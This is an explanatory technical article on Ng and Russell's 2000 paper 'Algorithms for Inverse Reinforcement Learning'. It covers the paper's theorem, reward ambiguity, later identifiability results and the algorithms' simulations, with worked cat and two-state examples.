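# Ng and Russell's "Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2000)

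## The problem the paper posed

*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) is an eight-page paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, computer scientists then at the University of California, Berkeley. It appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning. In reinforcement learning, a branch of AI, a programmer normally defines what counts as success, and a program works out how to behave. Ng and Russell posed the inverse problem of working out what an agent is optimising from its behaviour, assuming that behaviour is optimal.

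### Reinforcement learning, the usual way round

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a reward that depends on where it ends up, and gradually finds the behaviour that brings in the most reward over time. For example, a cat might live in a house with a cold hall and a warm kitchen, where the door between them sticks about a third of the time. Only the kitchen is pleasant. Nobody tells the cat what to do, but after some days of trying things it learns to push the door when it is in the hall and stay put when it is in the kitchen.

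Researchers model such situations with a Markov decision process (MDP), a framework that the mathematician Richard Bellman and the engineer Ronald Howard introduced around 1960. It took a while to reach AI. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, recalled that most AI researchers did not know the notion when he was writing his 1994 textbook. An MDP has five parts:

- **States.** The situations the agent can be in: here, hall and kitchen.
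- **Actions.** What the agent can do: stay, or push the door.
- **Transition probabilities**, P(s′ | s, a). The chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. Pushing the door from the hall leads to the kitchen with probability 2/3 and leaves the cat in the hall with probability 1/3. "Markov" means that these chances depend on the present state and action only, not on the history before them.
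- **A discount factor**, γ, between 0 and 1. A reward one step from now counts γ times as much as the same reward today. Give the cat γ = 1/2, which makes it rather impatient.
- **A reward function**, R(s). A number for each state: 1 for the kitchen, 0 for the hall. Ng and Russell let the reward depend on the state alone; many other authors let it depend on the action too.

A policy, π, is a rule that says which action to take in each state. The cat's habit is a policy. The value function of a policy gives the expected discounted sum of rewards from a state onward:

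$$V^\pi(s) = E\left[R(s_0) + \gamma R(s_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2) + \dots \mid s_0 = s, \pi\right]$$

Nobody has to add up an infinite series to find it. The value of a state is the reward there plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands next, and this is the Bellman equation:

$$V^\pi(s) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, V^\pi(s')$$

In the kitchen, the cat stays, so the kitchen's value is V = 1 + ½V, which gives V = 2. In the hall, the cat pushes the door, so the hall's value is V = 0 + ½(⅔ × 2 + ⅓V), which gives V = 0.8.

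The action value Q is the worth of taking some action a once and going back to the policy afterwards:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V^\pi(s')$$

Sitting in the hall for one step is worth 0.4, against 0.8 for pushing the door. Pushing the door from the kitchen is worth 1.6, against 2 for staying. So the cat cannot gain by a single departure from its habit in either room, and by a basic theorem about MDPs that is enough to make the habit the best of all possible policies. A policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, it picks an action whose Q is the highest available. For the optimal policy the Bellman equation therefore becomes

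$$V^*(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V^*(s')$$

The optimality condition is central to the 2000 paper. It can be used to check whether a policy is optimal for a known reward, and also whether a candidate reward would make a known policy optimal.

Real animals and people do not always pick the best action. A Boltzmann-rational agent picks action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/σ), so the worse an action is, the less likely the agent is to pick it. With σ = 1 and the values above, the cat in the hall would push the door about 60 per cent of the time, and that share would approach 100 per cent as σ approaches zero. Ng and Russell assumed an agent that always picks the best action.

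### The question turned around

Russell had stated the inverse problem two years earlier in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998), a three-page paper for a conference on computational learning theory. The task is to determine the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances. The observer also has measurements of the agent's sensory inputs, if needed, and a model of the environment, if available.

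The two conditional items affect what an observer can infer from behavior. An observer who sees the cat push at a stuck door needs to know whether the cat could tell that it was stuck. Without knowing how likely the door was to open, the observer also cannot calculate what the cat stood to gain by pushing it, or what it gave up.

Russell later gave an everyday example in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015). A household robot sees its owner crawl out of bed, grind up "some brown round things in a very noisy machine", do something complicated with steam and milk, and then seem happy. The robot should learn that coffee is part of what this person values in the morning. The owner's apparent happiness makes the example easier than the formal problem, in which the observer gets only states and actions.

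Ng and Russell made the 1998 statement mathematically precise. In their version, the agent behaves optimally and the observer knows the whole MDP except the reward function R. In the easier case, the observer also knows the complete policy, including what the agent would do in states where it has never been observed. In the harder and more realistic case, the observer has only a finite set of trajectories, which are records of the agent moving from state to state. These are strong assumptions, and a biologist studying bees could not take any of them for granted.

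In the cat example, the observer knows the layout of the house, how likely the door is to open, and the cat's habit of pushing it. The observer wants to find a reward for each room that makes this habit optimal. Rewards of 0 for the hall and 1 for the kitchen work, but so do 0 and 5. Even 0 for both rooms works, because the cat then loses nothing by pushing the door. Ng and Russell called this problem of multiple solutions degeneracy, and most of their technical work addresses it.

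### Two reasons to want the answer

The first reason was scientific. By the 1990s researchers were using reinforcement learning to model how animals learn, including foraging bees and singing birds. But the modeller had to supply the reward, and for a bee the obvious choice was nectar. Ng and Russell pointed out that a bee may also weigh flight time and the risks of the trip. No theory fixes in advance how many seconds of flight a drop of nectar is worth, so researchers have to determine such weights by observation.

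Russell's 1998 abstract cites two studies of horses that show how easily a modeller can misidentify what an animal is minimising. Hoyt and Taylor (1981) found that horses use the gait that requires the least energy at each speed, which suggests that they minimise energy. Farley and Taylor (1991) had horses carry extra weight and concluded that they switch from trot to gallop when the forces on muscle and bone reach a critical level. Under ordinary conditions, energy use and these forces are correlated closely enough that an observer could mistake one for the other.

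The second reason came from engineering, where a suitable reward can be hard to write down. Rawat and Rust's *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives chess as an easy case, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Driving is harder. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), an Encyclopedia of Machine Learning entry by Ng and his former student Pieter Abbeel, lists some of what a good driver trades off: speed, following distance, choice of lane, how often to change lanes, and distance from the kerb. Every driver balances these things, but hardly any could say how much weight they give each one. Abbeel and Ng add that engineers who try to specify such a reward often spend much of their effort adjusting it until the optimal behaviour is the one they wanted.

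A simpler approach is to skip the reward and train a program to copy what a person does in each situation. Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN system had learned to steer a vehicle this way by 1989. To justify inferring the reward instead, Ng and Russell argued that "the reward function often provides a much more parsimonious description of behavior" than the policy does. In chess, for example, the reward takes one line to write, while a policy has to specify a move for every position that could arise.

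Ng and Russell also claimed that the reward is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. If the cat moves to a house where the kitchen is up a flight of stairs, the policy "push the door" becomes useless, but "warm is good, cold is bad" is still true, and a cat that plans can derive a new policy from it.

This argument depends on how a task is built, and it does not hold for every task. A thermostat's policy, for example, is about as short as its goal. Someone who transfers a reward to a new environment also has to solve the new MDP from scratch, with a model of it or a lot of trial and error, whereas a copied policy runs at once. And the argument applies only to the true reward, not to every reward that fits the observed behavior. Rawat and Rust describe a self-driving car whose designers infer a reward from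 city traffic and fail to separate what drivers want from how city traffic moves. The car may drive well in the city but badly on country roads, which is the failure that learning a reward was supposed to prevent.

In the abstract of *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell name two uses for the method: acquiring a skill from an expert and finding out what a natural system optimises. They do not list AI safety, though Russell later applied the idea to it.

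### Who had asked before

The question was nearly forty years old by 2000. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, started from an optimal policy and the constraints of a control problem and worked back to the criteria that would produce that policy. Their ten-page memorandum for the RAND Corporation solved some simple cases. Later writers tend to credit Rudolf Kalman instead, whose formulation came a year after the memorandum but went much further. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), for example, calls Kalman's formulation the first.

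A control law is the engineering equivalent of a policy, such as an autopilot's rule of turning the rudder in proportion to the error in heading. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964), Kalman sought all the performance indices, or measures of cost, for which a given control law is optimal. He gave a complete analysis for the case where the system and the law are linear and constant over time, the controller can measure every state variable, there is only one control variable, and the cost is quadratic, so that doubling an error quadruples its cost. A study under a NASA contract in the 1960s applied the idea to people. It assumed that a human operator was optimizing something and tried to compute what it was. In 1994 Stephen Boyd and colleagues extended Kalman's analysis to the general linear-quadratic problem. They expressed the conditions as linear matrix inequalities, which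 are constraints that a computer can handle efficiently even with many unknowns.

All this work on inverse optimal control was limited to linear systems and quadratic costs. Economists had fewer such restrictions and came closer to what Ng and Russell would do. Thomas Sargent (1978) estimated firms' demand for labour on the assumption that firms plan ahead with rational expectations. John Rust (1987) studied Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, and decided each month whether to replace each bus's engine. Zurcher had to weigh the expense of replacing an engine too early against the risk of a breakdown with passengers aboard. Rust modelled the decision as an MDP, with mileage as the main state, and used the company's records to estimate the costs that Zurcher must have been weighing. This was essentially inverse reinforcement learning, thirteen years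 before Ng and Russell's paper. Russell knew of this tradition, as his 1998 abstract cites Sargent and a paper by Rust, "Do people behave according to Bellman's principle of optimality?"

Economists call the method dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust compare it with inverse reinforcement learning and find largely the same mathematics, down to the Boltzmann formula for the probability of each action. Rust has an interest in the comparison, since he did the bus engine study, but the formulas support it. The two fields interpret the formula differently. In Rust's model the person always takes the best action, but sees things that the economist does not, and so appears to choose partly at random. In much of the later machine-learning work, the agent itself chooses partly at random. Ng and Russell's basic formulation had no randomness in the choices at all, which is a real weakness compared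 with the older work. Rust could treat an odd decision by Zurcher as one more data point, but under strict optimality a single mistake in the observed policy is enough to rule out the true reward.

The economist Robert Lucas made a similar argument about transfer in 1976. He argued that a model that only summarises past behaviour is a poor guide to what people will do once the government changes the rules, and that a model of their preferences is a better one. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily. The tax had varied little, so past behaviour alone could not show what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated what Danish car owners wanted and then computed how they would act under other taxes. Ng and Russell's case for recovering a reward instead of copying a policy is the same. If we can estimate what an expert driver wants,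 for example, we can compute how they would drive on other roads.

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* credits Ng and Russell with bringing Kalman's problem into MDPs. That is fair for control theory and machine learning, but Rust had already modelled Zurcher's engine replacements as an MDP. Nor were Ng and Russell the first to see that behaviour does not uniquely determine preferences, which Rawat and Rust trace in economics to Hotz and Miller (1993) and Rust (1994). Economists usually removed some of the ambiguity by assumption, either giving the reward a known form with a few unknown parameters or fixing the reward of one action in each state beforehand. Ng and Russell assumed no particular form for the reward and, like Kalman, sought all the criteria that fit, for any MDP with finitely many states. Their answer was a set of linear inequalities,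 so a standard linear-programming solver could choose among the rewards that satisfied them. Rust had estimated Zurcher's costs to predict how many engines he would buy if the price changed, whereas Ng and Russell hoped to build a machine that could do the expert's job.

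## Which rewards fit the observed behaviour: the proofs

In the easier version of the problem, where the observer knows the agent's whole policy, Ng and Russell use a list of linear inequalities to describe every reward that fits. The proof is short enough to give in full.

### The optimality theorem

Suppose the MDP has N states. Let R be the column of N rewards and V the column of N values. Each action a has an N × N matrix P_a, whose row for state s lists the chances of landing in each state after taking a in s. We can relabel the actions separately in each state so that the policy always takes the action called a1, because the labels don't affect what the actions do. For the cat, pushing in the hall and staying in the kitchen both become a1.

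The theorem is that the policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0$$

Here I is the identity matrix, and the inequality has to hold in every row, which means in every state.

The proof starts from the Bellman equation for the observed policy, which in matrix form is V = R + γP_a1 V. Collecting the V terms gives (I − γP_a1)V = R. The matrix on the left always has an inverse when γ is below 1, namely the sum I + γP_a1 + γ²P_a1² + …, so

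$$V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$$

The second ingredient is the optimality condition. Action a1 must have a Q value at least as high as any other action's:

$$R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a_1) V(s') \ge R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a) V(s')$$

Because the reward depends only on the state, R(s) appears on both sides and cancels. Dividing by γ leaves P_a1 V ≥ P_a V. Substituting the formula for V gives the theorem's condition. Every step is reversible, so the condition is necessary and sufficient.

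The inverse matrix's entry for s and s′ is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ by an agent that starts in s and follows the policy. Multiplying the inverse matrix by R therefore turns rewards into long-run values. The factor P_a1 − P_a is the difference between the transition probabilities under the observed action and those under the alternative. With k actions there are N(k − 1) inequalities.

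The conditions on the reward R are all linear in R. This is a little surprising, because the usual problem of finding the best policy for a given reward is nonlinear, due to the maximum in the Bellman equation. Here the observer already knows the policy, so the maximum drops out.

### Two states, and many rewards

Take an MDP with two states and γ = 0.9. Action a1 always leads to state 2, action a2 always leads to state 1, and the agent always takes a1. State 2 then lasts forever, so V(2) = R2 + 0.9V(2), which gives V(2) = 10R2. From state 1 the agent collects R1 once and moves on, so V(1) = R1 + 9R2. The theorem requires V(2) ≥ V(1), or 10R2 ≥ R1 + 9R2, and this reduces to

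$$R_2 \ge R_1$$

The observer has learned only that state 2 is at least as good as state 1. The reward pairs (R1, R2) = (0,0), (5,5), (0,1) and (−1,1) all fit the observed behaviour.

The first two solutions are the extreme case of degeneracy. Like the zero rewards in the cat example, they fit the observed behaviour in any MDP, because the agent has nothing to gain or lose. The other solutions are also a problem, because any positive multiple of a fitting reward fits too, as does the sum of two fitting rewards. The feasible reward set is therefore a cone with its tip at zero.

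An obvious fix, requiring the observed policy to be the only optimal one, excludes the zero reward but not rewards arbitrarily close to it. The inequality becomes strict, R2 > R1, which rules out (0,0) and (5,5) but still allows (0, 0.001) and (0, 0.000001). Ng and Russell recognized this limitation, according to Skanda Vaidyanath's online review of the paper.

If the agent is only ever going to live in these two states, none of this matters, because any reward with R2 > R1 produces the right behaviour. It matters when someone uses the reward elsewhere, which was Ng and Russell's main argument for inferring one. Suppose that an agent in state 1 can now either quit, receiving 0 ever after, or wait. Each step of waiting has a 5 per cent chance of taking it to state 2 for good. The value W of waiting satisfies

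$$W = R_1 + 0.9\,(0.05 \times 10R_2 + 0.95\,W), \quad \text{so} \quad W = \frac{R_1 + 0.45R_2}{0.145}$$

Quitting is worth R1, the reward for the current step. Under (0,1), waiting is worth about 3.10 and quitting 0, so the agent should wait. Under (−1,1), waiting is worth about −3.79 and quitting −1, so it should quit. The two rewards fit the old behaviour equally well but make opposite actions optimal in the new situation.

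The pair (−1,1) is (0,1) doubled and then lowered by 1, and on the original two states such a change leaves the best policy the same whatever the transition probabilities. The advice differs only because quitting leads to a third outcome whose reward is fixed at 0. If that reward were also lowered to −1, quitting would be worth −10 and waiting would be better again. The old behaviour contained no information about how the two states compare with leaving them.

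### Potential shaping

A year before the inverse reinforcement learning paper, Ng and Russell had worked with Daishi Harada on a related question: how can a programmer add bonuses to a reward, say to speed up learning, without changing which policy is best? Their answer was potential shaping. Give each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add to the reward for moving from s to s′ the amount

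$$\gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Along any path, these additions cancel in pairs, because the bonus for entering a state is subtracted at the next step, when the agent leaves it. Only −Φ of the starting state remains. Every policy's value from that state therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies does not change.

In the two-state example, starting from the reward (0,1) and setting Φ(1) = 0 and Φ(2) = 10 gives a reward of 9 for moving from state 1 to state 2, 0 for staying in state 2, and −9 for going back. The original reward was for being in state 2, whereas the new one is for getting there. These describe quite different wants, but an optimal agent would act the same way under either reward in any environment with the same discount factor.

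The 1999 theorem also has a converse, given in the course notes *Inverse RL*. If an added term does not have this form, it changes the optimal policy for some transition probabilities and some base reward. So potential shaping terms are the only additions that preserve the optimal policy for all transition probabilities and base rewards.

Most of this family lies outside the 2000 paper, because the added term depends on where the agent goes next, and Ng and Russell let rewards depend only on where it is. In the two-state example, both states are reachable from either one, so the term depends on the current state alone only if Φ(1) = Φ(2), in which case it adds the same constant to both rewards. *IRL Identification Boundaries*, in the documentation for the econirl software package, derives the same conclusion for larger problems, given deterministic transitions and a condition on how the states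 connect. That derivation concerns agents with Boltzmann-type choice, whose behaviour gives exact equations. A perfectly optimal agent's behaviour gives only inequalities, so a whole cone of rewards remains even after restricting rewards to states removes shaping.

Even the leftover constant can cause problems. Shaping requires a potential of zero wherever an episode ends, so a constant potential on the other states adds a one-off reward or penalty when the episode ends. Adding a constant to the state rewards without that final adjustment changes how attractive it is to end the episode.

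### Observing the agent in more than one environment

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished ambiguity that no experiment can remove from ambiguity that a better experiment could remove. They called two rewards behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment built on the same states, and proved that this happens exactly when one reward is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. The rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1) therefore differ only in their units, an ambiguity they called representational unidentifiability. They included constant rewards in the same category, because an agent that is indifferent to everything may happen to act like any other agent.

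They called the remaining ambiguity experimental unidentifiability. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like another square, y, and pass through it when that adds no steps. The agent's behaviour in the first maze fits both explanations, but an experimenter can move the walls. In a maze where x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the agent goes to y, which shows roughly how much it values y compared with x.

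If the experimenter can choose any transition probabilities, a small number of environments is enough. The method has two stages:

1. **Find the best and worst states.** Put the states in pairs and let the agent either stay where it is or switch to the partner. Its choice shows which of the two it prefers. One environment can test all the pairs at once, so a knockout tournament finds the best state in about log₂ d rounds, where d is the number of states. A second tournament finds the worst.
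2. **Place every other state between them.** Offer the agent in state s a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and the best with probability 1 − α. Adjust α by repeated halving until the agent is close to indifferent. This also runs for all states at once.

The total number of environments needed grows in proportion to log(d/ε), where ε is the error allowed in each reward. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about twenty environments would be enough. The second stage resembles the way economists have long measured utility, by offering people gambles between a best and a worst outcome.

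The theorem assumes that the agent acts optimally in every environment and that the experimenter sees its complete policy in each one. Amin and Singh themselves thought it unrealistic that anyone could change an agent's environment at will. For an experimenter with a limited set of environments, they proved that a greedy rule, which always picks the environment guaranteed to eliminate the most rewards, needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible plan.

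They also simulated an agent in 10 × 10 mazes where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. They inferred the rewards from one maze at a time, using Ng and Russell's rule for picking one reward out of the feasible set, and repeated this for 100 mazes with many settings of the rule. Even with the best combination of settings, the largest error in a maze averaged more than 5, half of the largest reward, although the method had the agent's complete policy.

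### What an agent's mistakes reveal

A perfectly optimal agent's choices show only which action is better, but a Boltzmann-rational agent's choices also show by how much, because it makes a mistake less often when the mistake loses more reward. In the two-state example, the gap in Q value between a1 and a2 is 0.9(R2 − R1). With σ = 1, an agent with rewards (0,1) takes a1 about 71 per cent of the time, and an agent with (−1,1) about 86 per cent. With (0,0) or (5,5) it takes each action half the time, so constant rewards no longer fit every behaviour. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) objects on these grounds to the habit of using constant rewards as proof that the problem is hopeless. It gives necessary and sufficient conditions for identifying the reward in deterministic MDPs where the agent maximises reward plus entropy, a measure of how random its choices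 are.

For that kind of agent we can write down exactly what the policy leaves open. Rearranging the equations that Rawat and Rust give for its choices yields

$$r(s,a) = \sigma \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s')$$

The observer knows the choice probabilities π and, by assumption, σ, γ and P, but not V. Substituting any V into the formula gives a reward r that produces exactly the observed behaviour. The data therefore leave one free number for each state, and the last two terms show that this freedom is potential shaping again, with the average taken over the states the action might lead to.

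In 2021 Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Łukasz Szpruch proved that a second set of observations can remove this ambiguity. The agent must have the same reward both times, but either a different discount factor or a sufficiently different environment. Each set of observations gives its own version of the formula, with its own V, and both must hold for the same r. In the two-state example with two discount factors, this gives four equations, one for each state and action, which are just enough to determine the reward up to a constant. A second environment is the more practical option, because nobody can make a person more patient on request while keeping everything else they want the same.

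This is a much stronger result than Ng and Russell's cone, but it relies on the agent's errors following the exponential formula with a known σ. If people err in some other way, the same calculation produces false rewards from their errors. Knowing the rewards only up to a constant can also leave it unclear what the agent should do when it gets a new option. The rewards (−1,1) and (0,2) differ by a constant and produce identical behaviour in the original two states, including mistakes. But if the agent can also quit, it should quit under the first reward and wait under the second.

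### What different kinds of data leave undetermined

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts, Russell and colleagues, 2023) works out which rewards fit the data equally well for a range of data sources, including people's comparisons of two behaviours. It assumes unlimited data, a person whose behaviour matches the model exactly, and rewards that may depend on the state, the action and the next state.

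| Data | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| An optimal policy that uses every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in each state |
| A Boltzmann-rational policy | Potential shaping, and redistribution among chance outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of short stretches of behaviour | Only the rewards of transitions that cannot happen |
| Error-free comparisons of the same stretches | Also the scale, and in some environments much more |

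The same reason as before explains the last two rows, which look the wrong way round. A person who never errs gives the same answer whether they prefer A slightly or enormously, while a noisy judge's error rate shows how strong the preference is. Inferring that strength again depends on the exact shape of the noise.

When rewards depend on the outcome of an action, they can be redistributed among chance outcomes without changing the average, an ambiguity that Ng and Russell's state-only rewards do not have. Suppose the cat's push opens the door two times in three. A reward of 3 for a push that opens the door and 0 for one that fails averages 2. So does a reward of 0 for success and 6 for failure, and no amount of watching this cat would distinguish the two. If the hinges are then oiled so that the door opens nine times in ten, the averages become 2.7 and 0.6. Skalse and colleagues proved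 a general version of this result. Wherever a new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones, one can choose any expected rewards, and some reward that fits the old data perfectly will produce them.

Their results are more encouraging when the aim is only to compute an optimal policy for the environment the data came from. Almost every data source they studied is good enough for that. The exception is error-free comparisons, which give the order of preferences but not their strength, which an agent needs to know when outcomes are uncertain.

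### Working with the whole feasible set

Since behaviour in one environment rarely singles out a reward, some researchers have stopped trying to choose one at the outset. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, in *Offline Inverse RL*, trace this change to a 2021 paper by Metelli and colleagues, which estimated the whole set of feasible rewards and postponed the choice among them. In a way this returns to Ng and Russell's theorem, which describes that set, and stops before their next step of choosing one reward from it. For the agent deciding whether to quit, a method like this should report that some feasible rewards favour waiting and others favour quitting. Most of the early algorithms for estimating the set assumed a learner that could interact with the environment and query the expert freely. Lazzati and colleagues set out to estimate it from existing records.

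Imperfect demonstrators can make the set smaller. Suppose a second agent in the two-state example always takes a2 and so stays in state 1, and we know it loses at most 9 in discounted reward by doing so. Its loss is 9(R2 − R1), so R2 − R1 can be at most 1. This keeps (0,1) in the set but removes (−1,1), which the optimal agent's behaviour alone could not rule out. Riccardo Poiani and colleagues analysed this combination of an optimal expert and worse ones in 2024.

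Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, removed the need for an optimal expert. Their method takes several demonstrators, each with a stated limit on how far from optimal they are, and keeps only the rewards under which all of them stay within their limits. These constraints are linear too. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of rewards and may shrink it, and if the stated limits are correct, the true reward always stays in the set. They also proved that the demonstrators need not be nearly optimal. If their mistakes are varied enough and the limits tight enough, the remaining rewards can all make the unseen optimal policy optimal, or nearly so.

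They tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one shortcut. They measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best policy under the inferred reward, so zero is a perfect score. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. A standard maximum-entropy method, which fits one reward to all the pooled demonstrations, improved only from 0.564 to 0.550. Pooling makes frequent behaviour look worth doing, and here most demonstrators made the same detours.

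In a second test, five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools, and a small language model learned from their work how to score answers. The model ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 64 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Both tests used artificial demonstrators. The researchers designed the gaps in their knowledge, and those gaps fit the theory better than ordinary human error would.

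A reward that is equal everywhere is still a degenerate solution, because it makes every demonstrator optimal and so satisfies any set of limits. To exclude it, Kim and colleagues pick the reward that best separates the demonstrators from some policy known to be worse, such as acting at random. The limits are also hard to set, because someone has to say how far from optimal each demonstrator is before knowing what that demonstrator was trying to achieve. Loose limits let in more wrong rewards, but limits that are too tight can exclude the right one. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance.

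## The algorithms and how they performed

A cone of rewards satisfies the condition in Ng and Russell's theorem, so anyone who wants to use a reward has to pick one. Ng and Russell proposed three algorithms for this, and all three favour rewards under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin. They call these selection rules "natural heuristics" in the abstract. The theorem doesn't imply that the reward an algorithm picks is the one the agent has.

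### Known policy, finite states

In the first algorithm, the observer knows the transition probabilities and the complete policy. For each state, take the gap in value between the observed action and the best alternative. Add up the gaps, then subtract a penalty λ times the sum of the absolute rewards:

$$\max_R \; \sum_{s} \min_{a \ne a_1} \left\{ \big(P_{a_1}(s) - P_a(s)\big)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \right\} - \lambda \sum_s |R(s)|$$

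Here P_a(s) is row s of the matrix P_a, and the expression in braces is the gap in Q value divided by γ. The reward must also satisfy the theorem's inequalities, and no reward may exceed a chosen bound Rmax in absolute value.

The minimum and the absolute values are not linear, but both can be replaced in a standard way with extra unknowns and linear constraints. For the minimum, each state gets an unknown that may not exceed any of its gaps. Maximising the sum of these unknowns raises each one to the state's smallest gap. A second extra unknown per state handles the absolute value similarly, so the whole problem becomes a linear program with three unknowns per state, including the reward.

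The solution changes abruptly when λ crosses a threshold, λ0. Doubling every reward doubles both the gaps and the penalty, so a reward function that scores above zero at one scale does so at every scale. If λ is above λ0, every reward function scores below zero except the one that is zero everywhere, so the program returns that one. Just below λ0, some reward function scores above zero, and the solver scales it up until at least one state reaches Rmax. Ng and Russell suggested setting λ just below λ0 to get the simplest reward function that isn't zero everywhere.

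In the two-state example, the gap is R2 − R1 in both states. With Rmax = 1, the program maximises

$$2(R_2 - R_1) - \lambda\,(|R_1| + |R_2|)$$

Raising R2 or lowering R1 from zero adds 2 per unit to the objective and subtracts a penalty of λ, so the program returns (−1,1) for any λ below 2 and (0,0) for any λ above 2. If the true reward is (0,1), the algorithm misses it in both cases. At exactly λ = 2, (0,1) is one of infinitely many tied solutions. The error matters if the agent can also quit, because opposite actions are then optimal under the true and recovered rewards.

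The result for the cat is no better. Below its threshold of 1.6, the program assigns a reward of 1 to the kitchen and −1 to the hall, so a cat that merely likes the kitchen is represented as hating the hall just as much.

This happens because adding the same constant to every reward leaves the gaps unchanged. If raising the reward in one state widens the gaps, raising the rewards in all the other states by the same amount must narrow them equally. With two states, the other state accounts for all of that narrowing, so it gets a large negative reward. In a larger problem with one goal, each of the other states can account for so little of it that the penalty sets their rewards to zero and only the goal keeps one. The heuristic is therefore better suited to large problems with a single goal than to the two-state case.

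### Large state spaces and sampled behaviour

A car's position and speed vary continuously, so no table can list a reward for every state. The second algorithm writes the reward as a weighted sum of d fixed features:

$$R(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \alpha_i\, \phi_i(s)$$

A feature might be 1 when the car is in the right-hand lane and 0 otherwise. The designer picks the features, and the algorithm finds their weights α, each between −1 and 1. Because the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the value of a policy is V = α1V1 + … + αdVd, where V_i is the policy's value when feature φ_i is the whole reward. The optimality conditions are therefore still linear in the weights.

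There are now infinitely many conditions, one for every state and alternative action, so the algorithm checks only a large sample of states. The features may also be too crude to express any reward other than zero that satisfies all the conditions. Ng and Russell therefore allowed violations but counted them double, so a state where the observed action looks worse by 1 cancels a gain of 2 elsewhere. They chose the factor of 2 by judgement. Because violations are allowed, the observed policy may not be optimal under the reward the algorithm finds.

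The third algorithm is for an observer who has only recorded trajectories. It needs a simulator that can run any policy, and a method for finding the best policy under any given reward. It starts with the expert's trajectories and one random policy, then repeats two steps:

1. **Choose weights.** Estimate the value of the expert's behaviour and of every policy found so far, as functions of the weights. Choose the weights that put the expert furthest ahead, again counting double any policy that beats the expert.
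2. **Find a new rival.** Compute the best policy under the resulting reward, and add it to the list.

Suppose the features in the two-state example indicate which state the agent is in, and every run begins in state 1. The expert spends one step there and the other nine in state 2, so its value is α1 + 9α2. Suppose the random policy stays in state 1, which is worth 10α1. The difference is 9(α2 − α1), so the first step sets (α1, α2) to (−1, 1). The best policy under that reward is the expert's own, so the search ends with the expert's behaviour reproduced perfectly but the wrong reward.

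In general the loop runs until the user is satisfied, and each round requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem. In *Learning From Observing Behavior* (2024), Ron Parr, a computer scientist who taught the algorithm at Brown University, called it "not very practical/efficient" but an important first step.

### The simulations in the 2000 paper

Ng and Russell tested the algorithms on small simulated problems where they had set the true reward, so they could compare it with the reward the algorithms inferred. The first problem was a 5 × 5 grid. The agent starts in the bottom-left square and receives a reward of 1 in the top-right square. It can move in four directions, but 30 per cent of the time it moves at random. As they increased λ, the inferred reward became simpler.

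Two further tests used the mountain car, a standard problem in which a car, described by its position and velocity, has to get from a valley to the top of a hill. In the first version, the reward is −1 for every step until the car reaches the top. In the second, the goal is the bottom of the valley, where the reward is 1. The reward is 0 elsewhere, and γ = 0.99. Both tests used 26 evenly spaced bell-shaped (Gaussian) features. Arthur Fischer (2012), reviewing the method in a student paper at the Technical University of Darmstadt, judged the inferred mountain-car reward very close to the true one.

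The third algorithm got the most demanding test, on a continuous 1 × 1 square. Each action moved the agent 0.2 in some direction, plus noise of up to 0.1 in each coordinate. The reward was 1 in the top-right corner region, which covered 4 per cent of the square, and 0 elsewhere. The features were a 15 × 15 array of Gaussians, so the algorithm had 225 weights to find. It estimated each policy's value from 5,000 trajectories of 30 steps. Stopping at 30 steps loses little, because with γ = 0.9 later steps account for only about 4 per cent of the largest possible value.

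Ng and Russell compared the best policy under the inferred reward with the best policy under the true one. The policies' actions differed on 3 to 10 per cent of the square, but Ng and Russell found no significant difference in quality when they scored both policies with the true reward. This is possible because some actions in an open square are almost equally good. For example, an agent on the diagonal gets to the corner about as quickly by going up first as by going right first.

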